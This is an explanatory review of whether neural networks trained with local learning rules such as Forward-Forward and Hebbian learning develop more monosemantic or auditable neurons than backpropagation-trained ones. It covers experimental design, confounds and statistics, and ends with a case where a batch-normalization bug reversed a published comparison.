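# Testing whether locally trained neural networks contain more monosemantic or auditable features

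## The claim, the learning rules and the terms

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives over weighted connections and passes on a number, its activation. Training changes the weights until the network does its task. Nearly every network in wide use was trained with backpropagation, which computes an error at the output and passes it backward through the layers to calculate a gradient for each weight. The gradient measures how much, and in which direction, the error would change if that weight changed. The resulting networks work very well but are hard to interpret. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things, and no engineer decided what any neuron should represent.

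Some researchers expect networks to learn more monosemantic or auditable features under local learning rules, which update a layer or a connection from signals available there, without passing an error back through the whole network. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. They write that biological vision has highly selective neurons because it learns locally and not from a global error signal, and that similar algorithms should therefore be more likely to produce such neurons. Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and colleagues (2024) argue more loosely, in *Convolutional Channel-Wise Competitive Learning for the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, that backpropagation is partly responsible for the "black-box" character of neural networks and that their own layer-by-layer training is more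 transparent. They mean that each layer works as a classifier whose accuracy one can check separately, which is useful but has little to do with what a single neuron represents.

The hope for locally trained networks combines two claims. The first is that their neurons are more monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one recognizable concept. The second is that the networks are easier to audit, so that a person looking for a fault finds it more often or with less effort. The first claim does not guarantee the second, although clearer neurons sound as if they would make auditing easier.

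There is some evidence that monosemanticity and auditability do not always go together. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that training image-recognition networks so that neighbouring neurons behaved alike concentrated the computation in fewer places but did not make the neurons more monosemantic. This might still help an auditor, who would have less to search. (The study's score counted only the 100 image classes as concepts, so it could have missed neurons that came to respond more selectively to textures or parts.) Monosemantic neurons could also be of little help to an auditor. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a feature people can describe well in words need not be one that the network uses. An auditor could therefore examine many well-labelled neurons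 and miss a fault that involves none of them.

### Features, neurons and faults

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. For example, "contains stripes" could be a feature of an image network. The network can represent a feature in one neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a working definition in which a monosemantic unit responds to a single coherent feature and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. A neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars is polysemantic, and its activation alone does not tell an observer which of the two is in the picture. On a test set without cars, the same neuron would appear to detect only cats. If it fired for cats and dogs, its classification would depend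 on whether "pet" counts as one concept. The paper does not treat the terms as fixed formal definitions, because the judgment depends on the inputs, the scoring procedure and how fine the concepts are. This is acceptable when comparing learning rules, as long as all the networks are tested with the same images, scorer and list of concepts.

"Auditable" needs a stricter meaning than "transparent" or "interpretable", which are too loose for any network to fail. A network is auditable with respect to a specified fault if an inspector who does not know the answer can find that fault from the network's internals, with a measured success rate and amount of effort. Suppose an image classifier labels every picture with a small yellow square in the corner a "5". The audit then has a right answer, so one can measure how many inspectors find it, how many hours they need and how often they report a fault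 in a network that has none. The result holds for that fault, those inspectors and that amount of effort, and may not carry over to others.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for any test that scores single neurons.

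Consider a layer with two neurons and two features of strength $f_1$ and $f_2$. If one neuron carries $f_1$ and the other $f_2$, both are monosemantic. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$a_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each neuron now depends on both features, so each is polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. We can recover $f_1$ exactly as $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $f_2$ as $(a_2 - a_1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two features fit in two dimensions without superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind can still recover each one to a stated accuracy.

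A single neuron can encode two features. Let $a = f_1 - f_2$, where both features are nonnegative and usually zero. Then the positive part of $a$ recovers $f_1$ and the positive part of $-a$ recovers $f_2$, with errors only on the rare inputs where both features are present. Shi and colleagues report that with two such features in one dimension, the unexplained share of the variance approaches zero as the features become rarer, provided the decoder can set negative values to zero. The best purely linear decoder explains at most half the variance.

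*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) adds that polysemantic neurons appear even in networks with fewer features than neurons, where nothing forces features to share neurons. So a learning rule could improve neuron-level scores by reducing the overlap between features, or just by rotating them to line up with the neurons. Rotation alone helps only people who read neurons one at a time instead of searching for feature directions.

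### Backpropagation, and what "local" means

Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning*, give a notation in which the rules are easy to compare. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, let $O_j$ and $O_i$ be the activities of the two, and let $S_i = \sum_j w_{ij} O_j$ be the total input to neuron $i$, so that $O_i = f(S_i)$ for some function $f$. Backpropagation then changes the weight by

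$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto B_i\, O_j$$

where $B_i$ is the error that arrives at neuron $i$ from above. At the output it comes from the difference between the target and the actual output. For a hidden neuron it is $B_i = f'(S_i)\sum_k w_{ki} B_k$, a weighted sum of the errors of all the neurons $k$ that $i$ feeds into. In a ten-layer network, $B_i$ in the first layer therefore depends on the weights of all nine layers above it. Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning*, list what critics find implausible about this as a model of the brain: the backward pass reuses the forward weights, and no layer can compute its update until the layers above it have computed their errors.

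Whether a rule is local depends on which quantities count as available at the connection. Baldi and Sadowski note that if $B_i$ is declared available, backpropagation becomes local too. Here, $B_i$ does not count as available, because computing it requires a pass through the rest of the network. A learning rule also includes the optimizer, the procedure that turns such signals into weight changes. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. There is good reason to include the optimizer, since they found that changing it alone can change how many neurons take part in a computation.

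The rules below mostly keep the product form, a quantity at neuron $i$ times the activity of neuron $j$. They differ in where that quantity comes from.

### Forward-Forward

Geoffrey Hinton introduced Forward-Forward in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with another forward pass on different data. Tosato, Basile and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, follow his recipe for image classification. They black out one pixel per class in the top-left corner of each image, then light up one of those pixels to encode a label. An image with its true label is positive data, and an image with a wrong label is negative data.

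Each layer learns to respond strongly to the positive images and weakly to the negative ones. The measure of response is the layer's goodness, typically $G = \sum_i O_i^2$, the sum of its squared activations. Tosato and colleagues, who use the length of the activation vector instead, train each layer to minimize

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,G_{\text{neg}} - G_{\text{pos}}}\right)$$

which is small when positive images score well above negative ones. Other versions compare goodness with a threshold $\theta$; Tang and colleagues do so. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a single threshold, their type of loss is $-\log\sigma(G_{\text{pos}}-\theta) - \log\sigma(\theta-G_{\text{neg}})$. For neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise (rectified linear units, or ReLUs), differentiating gives the weight update:

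$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto +\,\sigma(\theta - G)\, O_i O_j \ \text{ on positive data}, \qquad \Delta w_{ij} \propto -\,\sigma(G - \theta)\, O_i O_j \ \text{ on negative data}$$

The factor in front is close to 1 while an image is on the wrong side of the layer's threshold and falls toward 0 once the image is well onto the right side. Every quantity in the formula is available within the layer.

Between layers, the method divides the activation vector by its length. Without this step, the next layer could separate positive from negative images by the length of the incoming vector alone and would not need to learn anything else. To classify a new image, the network processes one copy per class, each with a different label pixel lit, adds up the goodness across layers for each copy, and picks the label with the highest total.

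A neuron that fires for all the images of one class may seem monosemantic but be responding only to the label pixel, not to anything in the picture. Also, a sum of squares stays the same when the activation vector rotates, so this kind of goodness does not by itself favour one neuron per feature over a rotated mixture. If features do line up with neurons, something else must cause it, such as the cut-off at zero.

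Hinton's version was the first in the family, and later ones perform better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Tang and colleagues list 60.6% accuracy for Hinton's version, 75.8% for their own variant and 87.9% for backpropagation.

### Hebbian learning

Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are repeatedly active together. His book contains no equation, as Baldi and Sadowski remark, but the simplest reading is $\Delta w_{ij} \propto O_i O_j$. Left alone, this rule runs away: a stronger weight produces a stronger response, which produces a stronger weight. Oja's rule adds a term that holds it back:

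$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto O_i O_j - O_i^2\, w_{ij}$$

The decay grows with the square of the neuron's activity, so the neuron's weight vector settles at a fixed length. If the neuron is linear and its inputs average zero, the vector settles along the direction in which the inputs vary most.

Without competition, every neuron in the layer would find the same direction. Under winner-take-all, only the neuron with the strongest response to an input learns from that input. A common form of the update is $\Delta w_{ij} \propto y_i\,(O_j - w_{ij})$, with $y_i = 1$ for the winner and 0 for all the others. The winner's weights move toward the current input, which leaves other neurons to win on other inputs, and the layer gradually divides the data among its neurons. SoftHebb, one of the algorithms that Ororbia and colleagues review, uses a softer competition in which each neuron learns in proportion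 to its share of the total response.

Plain Hebbian learning doesn't use the correct answer, so the network needs a separate classifier on top. Baldi and Sadowski argue that stacked layers that learn only from local activity can form interesting representations, but cannot learn complex input-output functions unless information about the targets reaches the lower layers. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) provides this information by assigning groups of hidden neurons to classes and using both positive and negative activity products. This complicates any later scoring of the neurons, because if the designer assigns a neuron to the class "truck" before training, its preference for trucks doesn't show that Hebbian learning finds such features on its own.

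### Local losses

The third family keeps gradients and shortens the distance they travel. Each layer, or block of layers, gets its own small auxiliary classifier, which tries to predict the label from that layer's activations. If $a_{ci}$ is the auxiliary weight from neuron $i$ to class $c$, $p_c$ is the predicted probability of the class and $t_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, then for a single layer with the usual classification loss

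$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto f'(S_i)\, O_j \sum_c a_{ci}\,(t_c - p_c)$$

This is backpropagation through a single layer. The layer treats its input as given and sends no error to the layers beneath it. Every layer needs the label, however, so the method's error paths are local but its information about the task is not.

Papachristodoulou and colleagues do without the extra classifier. They divide a layer's channels (the feature maps of an image network) into one group per class and compute the goodness $G_j$ of each group $j$ as its mean squared activation. They then train the layer to give the true class's group the highest goodness, using the loss $-\log\left(e^{G_{\text{true}}}/\sum_j e^{G_j}\right)$. This formula combines Forward-Forward, a local loss and competition, and it removes the need for negative images. The class groups are again imposed by design.

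Three other methods fall between these families and backpropagation. Feedback alignment sends the output error backward through fixed random weights, so it doesn't need to reuse the forward weights, but it still relies on what *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) classes as a broadcast error. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and weights change by $\Delta w_{ij} \propto e_i O_j$, where $e_i$ is the prediction error at neuron $i$. This rule is local in form, though Chindemi and Grewe (2026) note in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* that these errors can reflect interactions throughout the hierarchy. Deep feedback control, as described by Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh (2026) in *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics*, compares the output with a target and uses the resulting global signal to steer every layer. Each layer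 then learns, through a local update, to produce the steered activity without that signal.

### Reasons to expect clearer neurons

Tang and colleagues rely on the argument from the brain, which is weaker than it looks. Ororbia and colleagues treat how the cortex assigns credit as an open question, and Fayyazi and colleagues think the cortex may combine local error correction with more global control. So nobody has established that cortical selectivity comes from local rules alone. Cortical neurons also aren't reliably monosemantic. Tosato and colleagues, summarizing the neuroscience, write that small groups of neurons fire together for a given stimulus and that single neurons often belong to several groups.

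Direct comparisons with brain recordings offer little support for the claim. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) reports that training makes networks less similar to early visual cortex, and that backpropagation does the most damage while local rules preserve substantially more of the similarity. But *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that networks with random weights also score above trained ones. The similarity that local rules preserve may therefore have been there before training, which makes it weak evidence that these rules produce monosemantic neurons.

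A more mechanical argument is that local rules lack a global error signal. Backpropagation can use any neuron to reduce any output error, so weights that serve one function can end up serving several others. Chindemi and Grewe call this weight entanglement and compare it to an electric motor in which every part contributes to every function, so that no worn part can be replaced without rebuilding the rest. A rule that corrects each layer from its own signals might produce less entanglement, but Chindemi and Grewe state that a local update does not by itself tie a function to an identifiable set of weights. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* argues against gradients on different grounds. A layer has many more ways to compute something with overlapping codes than with one neuron per feature, so gradient descent is more likely to settle on an overlapping code. If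 this is right, it also counts against Forward-Forward and local losses, which use gradient descent inside each layer, and Hebbian learning is the only family above to which it does not apply.

Competition seems the most promising of the three reasons, because learning only from the inputs it wins pushes a neuron directly toward specializing. However, *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) measured specialization and monosemanticity in the neurons of multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) and found that the first does not guarantee the second. Designers can also add competition to a network that learns by backpropagation, and any clearer neurons would then be due to the competition rather than to a local rule.

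### Reasons to doubt it

Part of the pressure toward polysemantic neurons comes from geometry rather than training. A space holds only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions, so a layer with more features than neurons must let some of them overlap, whatever learning rule set its weights. How much harm the overlap does depends on the data. Shi and colleagues explain that when features are rare, a nonlinear decoder can suppress most of the interference, and trained toy networks make use of this. Hebbian learning does not change how rare the features are.

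A local learning rule could avoid packing several features into each neuron by representing fewer features. A Forward-Forward layer trained to distinguish correct from incorrect image labels can discard any information that doesn't help with that task. With ten classes, its neurons might look monosemantic only because the layer contains nothing but ten class detectors. This would be of little help to an auditor if the fault involved something other than those classes.

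Correlated features in the training data are another problem. If wheels and windows always appear together in the training images, no rule can learn from those images to tell them apart. Plain Hebbian learning is especially prone to blending correlated features because it strengthens connections between units that are active together. Oja's rule finds the direction of greatest variation, which for correlated features is a blend of them. Without competition between neurons, a Hebbian neuron should, if anything, be more polysemantic than the hypothesis predicts.

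An effect of the objective could also be mistaken for an effect of the learning rule. Forward-Forward changes both the objective and how errors reach the weights, and Tosato and colleagues found that backpropagation on the Forward-Forward objective can produce similarly sparse activity. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, because most local methods come with their own objective.

Even a confirmed gain in selectivity would not settle whether locally trained networks are easier to audit. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes neurons selective for one output class as a once-promising candidate for interpretability through monosemanticity. In networks that performed well, these neurons turned out to be a side effect of training and not a workable way to interpret the model.

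### Why direct comparisons are scarce

A direct test would train networks with the same architecture, data and starting weights, varying the learning rule and the objective separately. Once the networks reached similar accuracy, all their neurons would be scored with one procedure, and auditors would examine the networks without knowing how each was trained. The test would also need many runs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks trained on one task all reach 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carries the answer has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. With only one network per learning rule, a difference of that size could not be attributed to the rule.

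Searches of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no study that does all this, though a journal may have published one that isn't on arXiv. The closest is by Sager and colleagues, who trained small networks on modular addition with backpropagation and with deep feedback control, which is only partly local. Both sets of networks learned the same algorithm, but those trained with feedback control spread it over more neurons. The study counted the neurons in use but didn't assess what each one represents. *Untrained CNNs* has much of the right design, with four learning rules and an untrained baseline on one architecture, but it measures similarity to human brain scans. Tang and colleagues score neurons for monosemanticity but have no network trained with backpropagation for comparison.

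The gap exists because people who develop alternatives to backpropagation mostly want something other than readable neurons. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) lists the practical attractions, which are that layers can update in parallel, less information has to move between them, and suitable hardware may use less energy. Researchers with those goals naturally ask how much accuracy they lose. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) reports that shallow networks classify a set of video clips with 61.9% accuracy under backpropagation and 60.6% under a Hebbian rule. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) reports 80.1% on CIFAR-10 for its Hebbian-type rules and 78.4% for a Forward-Forward network, but notes that the two differ too much in objective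 and architecture for a strict comparison. Sager and colleagues complain more generally that accuracy does not establish whether two methods learn the same computation.

Interpretability research developed almost entirely on networks trained by backpropagation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces its history from large image classifiers to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Locally trained networks of that size were not available. In 2024, Ororbia and colleagues wrote that energy-based methods such as predictive coding did not extend to very deep architectures, and that these methods had achieved their best results with image networks of a kind already about a decade old.

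## Choosing networks that can fairly be compared

Some learning rules would make the test uninformative. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* (2026), a review article that has not been peer-reviewed, explains that predictive coding and two related methods (equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning) compute the same gradient as backpropagation in the limiting case where the target only nudges the network's output instead of fixing it. Near that limit, a predictive coding network makes almost the same weight changes as backpropagation, so if its neurons were no clearer than those of a backpropagation-trained network, we would learn little about local learning. Forward-Forward, local losses and Hebbian learning with competition are better candidates because none of them aims to reproduce the global gradient. Researchers who want to include predictive coding can measure how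 closely its weight changes align with backpropagation's on the same images, and report that figure with the results.

A network trained with even the weakest learning rule has to be able to learn the task. The test images also need labels beyond the output classes, since otherwise a scorer can't recognize a neuron that responds to a texture or a part. Beyond that, the choice depends on how large a network each rule can train.

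### How large locally trained networks have become

In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a local method to train language models with 340 million to 2 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They believe these include the first locally trained language models with more than a billion parameters. At the largest size, the two-module version averages 45.8% on six standard tests and the four-module version averages 45.3%, compared with 46.1% for backpropagation.

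Training in these models is local only between modules. Each model has 24 layers, and the method blocks the error at one or three of the 23 boundaries between layers and uses ordinary backpropagation everywhere else. Each module also makes its training predictions through a copy of the last module's output weights, which carries some information down from the top of the network. If the neurons of such a model were no more monosemantic than usual, one could fairly object that most of the model was not locally trained.

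Dividing a network into more locally trained blocks increases its prediction error. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) measured this increase at 125 and 400 million parameters. With their simplest auxiliary network, the smaller model's error exceeded that of end-to-end training by 0.046 nats per token with two blocks and by 0.132 with four (a nat is a unit of information, and the baseline error was 2.771). They also found that the first block alone predicted almost as well as the whole stack. This complicates layer-by-layer comparison, because the tenth layer of a locally trained model may contribute much less to prediction than the tenth layer of the same model trained end to end.

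Image networks come closer to strict locality. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) reports the first successful use of Forward-Forward training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 51.6% accuracy. In *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu, 2026), a 16-layer network trained without backpropagation reached 73.0% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version. Letting gradients pass within blocks of layers raised this to 84.0%, 3.6 points below full backpropagation. Plain Forward-Forward is far behind these methods. In *NetworkFF* (Beigzad, 2025), a network with two layers of 500 neurons reached 92.0% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 81.0% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

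So a test can currently have strict locality or large scale, but not both. It probably makes sense to start with strictly local image networks trained on data such as CIFAR-10, where many training runs are feasible, and then run a second experiment on block-wise language models, varying the number of blocks. If locality makes neurons clearer, the effect should grow as the blocks get shorter.

### Separating the objective from the error path

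To separate the effect of a local rule from that of its objective, the experimenter can train each objective both with and without errors passing between layers. Suppose that layer $l$ has weights $W_l$ and its own loss $L_l$, and that the network has $K$ layers. End-to-end training on the sum of the losses changes the weights by

$$\Delta W_l \propto -\sum_{m=l}^{K} \frac{\partial L_m}{\partial W_l}$$

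so each layer also serves all the layers above it. Local training keeps only the term $m=l$. In code, the difference is a "stop-gradient" operation between layers, which passes activations forward unchanged and blocks errors on the way back. Moon and colleagues build their models this way. With the same weights, the two versions compute identical activations, and they differ only in how they learn.

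| Objective | Errors pass through all layers | Errors stop at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss at the output only | Ordinary backpropagation | Random hidden layers with a trained output layer |
| Classification loss at every layer | Backpropagation with auxiliary classifiers | Local losses |
| Goodness at every layer | Backpropagation on the Forward-Forward objective | Forward-Forward |

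Reading across a row shows the effect of the error path, and reading down a column shows the effect of the objective. Suppose that 10% of neurons are monosemantic under ordinary backpropagation, 30% under backpropagation on the Forward-Forward objective, and 32% under Forward-Forward. A researcher who compared only Forward-Forward with ordinary backpropagation would attribute all 22 points to the local rule, although 20 of them came from the objective. Tosato and colleagues' sparsity result makes such an outcome quite plausible.

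The middle row matters because auxiliary classifiers could change a network's features even when errors propagate through the whole network. Yin and colleagues applied the final output weights to their models' intermediate stages and found that the resulting predictions matched the final prediction 71–75% of the time, compared with 16–51% for intermediate layers under backpropagation. They trained no end-to-end model with the same auxiliary networks, so either blocking the errors or adding the classifiers could explain the gap. The classifiers would also make later probing partly circular.

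Plain Hebbian learning has no loss to send backward and does not fit into the table. The closest match for comparison is a backpropagation network with the same competition between neurons, for example one in which only the strongest neuron in each group stays active.

Three further networks test simpler explanations, and one of these is untrained. A random filter followed by a cut-off at zero responds more to some images than to others, so some neurons can pass a selectivity test before learning starts. The untrained network must have the same starting weights as the trained one. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared four learning rules, but two of them began with first-layer weights about 2.4 times larger than the others, so the single untrained network was a proper control for only some of the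 rules. Saving a copy of every network before its first update avoids this problem.

Another control is a backpropagation network trained to minimize $L + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|$, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and the second term penalizes activity. The experimenter raises $\lambda$ until this network's neurons are active about as rarely as those of the local network. If the backpropagation network's neurons then score just as well, sparse activity is enough to explain the result, and engineers could get the benefit without giving up backpropagation.

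The last control is a backpropagation network with the same weight constraints as the local network. It can rescale $w_i \leftarrow w_i/\lVert w_i\rVert$ after every update to match Oja's rule, or normalize the activations between layers to match Forward-Forward. Without this control, researchers could mistake an effect of small, even weights for an effect of local learning.

### Accuracy, width and tuning

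A network that classifies badly may have few polysemantic neurons because it represents few features. The accuracy gaps can be large. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, networks with the same architecture reach 75.0% on CIFAR-10 test images with backpropagation, 57.4% with STDP, 56.7% with predictive coding and 38.8% with feedback alignment. (STDP, or spike-timing-dependent plasticity, is a Hebbian-type rule in which the order of two neurons' spikes decides whether their connection strengthens or weakens.)

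One remedy is to save the backpropagation network many times during training and use the copy whose accuracy matches the local network's. But nobody would deploy a half-trained network, and its features may still be changing, so the test should also compare the best network each rule produces. If the local network has clearer neurons in both comparisons, low accuracy cannot explain the difference. If its neurons are clearer only when each rule is at its best, the reason may be that it has learned less. An advantage only at matched accuracy is harder to interpret, because stopping backpropagation early may have left its neurons unusually unclear. Plotting neuron scores against accuracy throughout training would help interpret these results.

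The match should use accuracy on test images. Earlier versions of *Untrained CNNs* reported accuracy on training images, which was 82.4% for backpropagation, compared with 75.0% on test images. Test accuracy is still a limited measure of the hidden layers, because the STDP and predictive coding networks used backpropagation to train their last two layers, and much of their accuracy may come from those layers.

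A wider layer has more room to give each feature its own neuron, so all the networks should have the same number of neurons in each corresponding layer. The experiment should run at two or more widths in case the result depends on width. Experimenters should also count the neurons that never respond, because these make a network effectively narrower.

Adamson (2025), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, shows that width also affects when layers learn. He trained networks with 2 to 32 layers of either 100 or 1,000 neurons. Deeper layers always improved later than shallow ones, and the delay was greater in the wide networks. A deep Forward-Forward layer may therefore be almost untrained when the corresponding backpropagation layer has finished learning. Tracking each layer's own accuracy shows whether the two are at comparable stages.

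Adamson's networks also use peer normalization, a common addition to Forward-Forward that keeps individual neurons from becoming extremely active or inactive. This could easily affect monosemanticity, because a detector for a rare feature should be inactive most of the time. Adamson lists peer normalization, along with the learning rate and batch size, among the possible confounds he did not test. Experimenters can test its effect by training Forward-Forward networks with and without it and by adding it to one of the backpropagation networks.

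The optimizer needs the same care, as Sager and colleagues' results suggest. In the four-rule comparison, the backpropagation networks were trained with the Adam optimizer, a gradually falling learning rate and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The feedback alignment networks were trained with plain gradient descent with momentum. Dropout seems especially likely to affect how a network spreads features over neurons, so either all of the networks should use it or none should.

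Tuning effort is harder to equalize. Moon and colleagues use the same settings for every method, which is simple but favours whichever method the settings happen to suit. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each method and pick the best by accuracy on held-out data. Picking settings by how interpretable the neurons look would be unfair, because a method with more trials would then win by luck. Methods trained on the same amount of data can also need different amounts of computation. In Moon and colleagues' smaller model with four blocks, the stronger auxiliary networks increase the computation needed for training by 78–97%.

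### When the class label is in the picture

In standard Forward-Forward, a neuron that seems to detect a class may be responding only to the label pixel. Adamson and Beigzad both train their networks with labels in the image. If label pixel $c$ is lit, a neuron in the first layer receives

$$S_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j + v_{ic}$$

where the sum covers the picture and $v_{ic}$ is the weight from the label pixel. False class detectors of this kind have a large $v_{ic}$ and weak picture weights.

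Training does not reward responses to the label alone. In balanced data, each label is lit equally often in positive and negative images, so such a response raises goodness equally for both. Positive and negative images differ in whether the label matches the picture. We should therefore expect many neurons to respond to the picture differently depending on which label is lit. These neurons are the most misleading because they do respond to the picture to some extent.

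The simplest test is to replace the label with a neutral one, for example by setting all ten label pixels to 0.1, and score the neurons again. If a neuron stops responding to its class, the label was probably driving it. But training may not have included neutral labels, so the neuron could also have stopped responding because the input was unfamiliar.

A better test presents the network with every image paired with every label. All of these pairs occur in training, the correct ones as positive data and the rest as negative data. Imagine a neuron with an average activation of 0.9 for sevens labelled "7", 0.7 for other digits labelled "7", 0.2 for sevens with other labels and 0 for everything else. On correctly labelled images it fires only for sevens, but testing all the pairs shows that 0.7 of its 0.9 comes from the label. The test would also find neurons that fire whenever the label matches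 the picture, whatever the digit. These respond to a single concept, "correct label", which a list of image classes would not include. Deeper layers should be tested the same way, since the label influences them through the layers below.

Another option is to use a variant that never puts the label in the input. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that Hinton's version needs the label alongside the image because it uses fixed, equal weights to combine a layer's activity into a single number, which can only distinguish good inputs from bad ones. The method of Papachristodoulou and colleagues avoids this by computing a separate goodness value for each class. But it assigns channels to classes in advance, so only a channel's selectivity for something other than its assigned class would be evidence about local learning.

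Unsupervised Forward-Forward avoids both problems. Its positive data are real images, and its negative data are artificial ones, such as patchworks of two different pictures. A separate classifier learns the labels afterward. This is probably the cleanest version for testing monosemanticity, but *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* describes the design of negative data as ad hoc, and a network trained on patchworks might learn to detect the seams. Running the test with two kinds of negative data would show how much the features depend on that choice.

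### Counting networks, not neurons

Suppose an experimenter trains five networks with each learning rule and scores 1,000 neurons per network. Each rule then has 5,000 scores but only five independent observations, because neurons in the same network are shaped by the same starting weights, order of training images and other chance effects of the training run.

The size of the mistake is easy to calculate. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation between networks and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between neurons in one network. With $m$ networks of $n$ neurons each, the standard error of the average score is

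$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}}$$

If $\sigma_b$ is 5 points and $\sigma_w$ is 20, five networks of 1,000 neurons give a standard error of about 2.25 points. Treating all 5,000 neurons as independent gives 0.29, which is almost eight times too small. Scoring 10,000 neurons per network would only reduce the standard error to 2.24, while training 20 networks of 1,000 neurons would reduce it to about 1.13.

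Pairing makes better use of a small number of runs. For each random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, the experimenter trains one network with each rule and takes the difference in score. If the rules were equivalent, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. A permutation test therefore flips the signs in every possible way and counts how often the average is at least as large as the one observed. Five seeds allow $2^5 = 32$ patterns of signs, so however large the effect, the p-value can't be lower than $1/32 \approx 0.031$ in a one-sided test or $2/32 = 0.0625$ in a two-sided test, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With eight seeds, the minimum two-sided p-value is $2/256 \approx 0.008$, which leaves some room to correct for testing several rules.

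The studies of large models have far fewer runs. Yin and colleagues average three seeds for their quality scores. Moon and colleagues train each configuration once, although they estimate that prediction error varies between runs by about 0.0025 nats. One run is enough to compare prediction errors that differ by ten times that amount, but it would not be enough to compare neuron scores, because nobody has measured how much those vary between runs for these models. Small networks make better statistics possible. Adamson, for example, trained 30 seeds for each of ten configurations.

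### A comparison that a software defect reversed

The two comparisons with brain recordings mentioned earlier come from a series by Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher. He reached a wrong conclusion even though the series had many of the features recommended above, including a shared architecture, five seeds and an untrained control.

The networks had three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and were trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or STDP. Leutenegger then showed them 720 photographs of objects, which three people had already viewed in a brain scanner. For every pair of photographs, he calculated how much the network's responses differed, and did the same for responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. He used the correlation between these two sets of differences to measure the network's similarity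 to V1.

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* originally reported that backpropagation lost 90% of this similarity in its first pass through the data, while predictive coding lost 25% and STDP 31%. The pattern held across all five seeds. An appealing explanation was that a global error signal changes the early layers more than local signals do.

The cause was batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's signal by its average and spread. It calculates these from the current batch of images during training, but should use stored values during evaluation. In the code for predictive coding and STDP, the command that switches a network to evaluation did nothing, so these networks kept rescaling each test batch by its own statistics. This removed the drift in activation that the study was measuring, so the networks seemed to have preserved their similarity.

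Leutenegger published a correction in August 2026. With the defect fixed, similarity to V1 fell by 0.040 under predictive coding and by 0.031 under backpropagation. Under STDP, the original result was a rise of 0.004, and the corrected result is a fall of 0.018. That is still a smaller fall than backpropagation's, but STDP also had different starting weights and a different optimizer.

The repair also exposed how little predictive coding had trained the network. Over 40 passes through the data, it had changed the first layer's weights by 2.1% of their original size and had never updated the third layer. Backpropagation had changed the same layers by 29.4% and 119.2%. The predictive coding network was therefore close to an untrained network with a trained classifier on top, which its 56.7% accuracy did not reveal. Leutenegger suspects that even the corrected loss of similarity came from changes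 in the stored normalization values rather than from the learning rule, but has not tested this directly.

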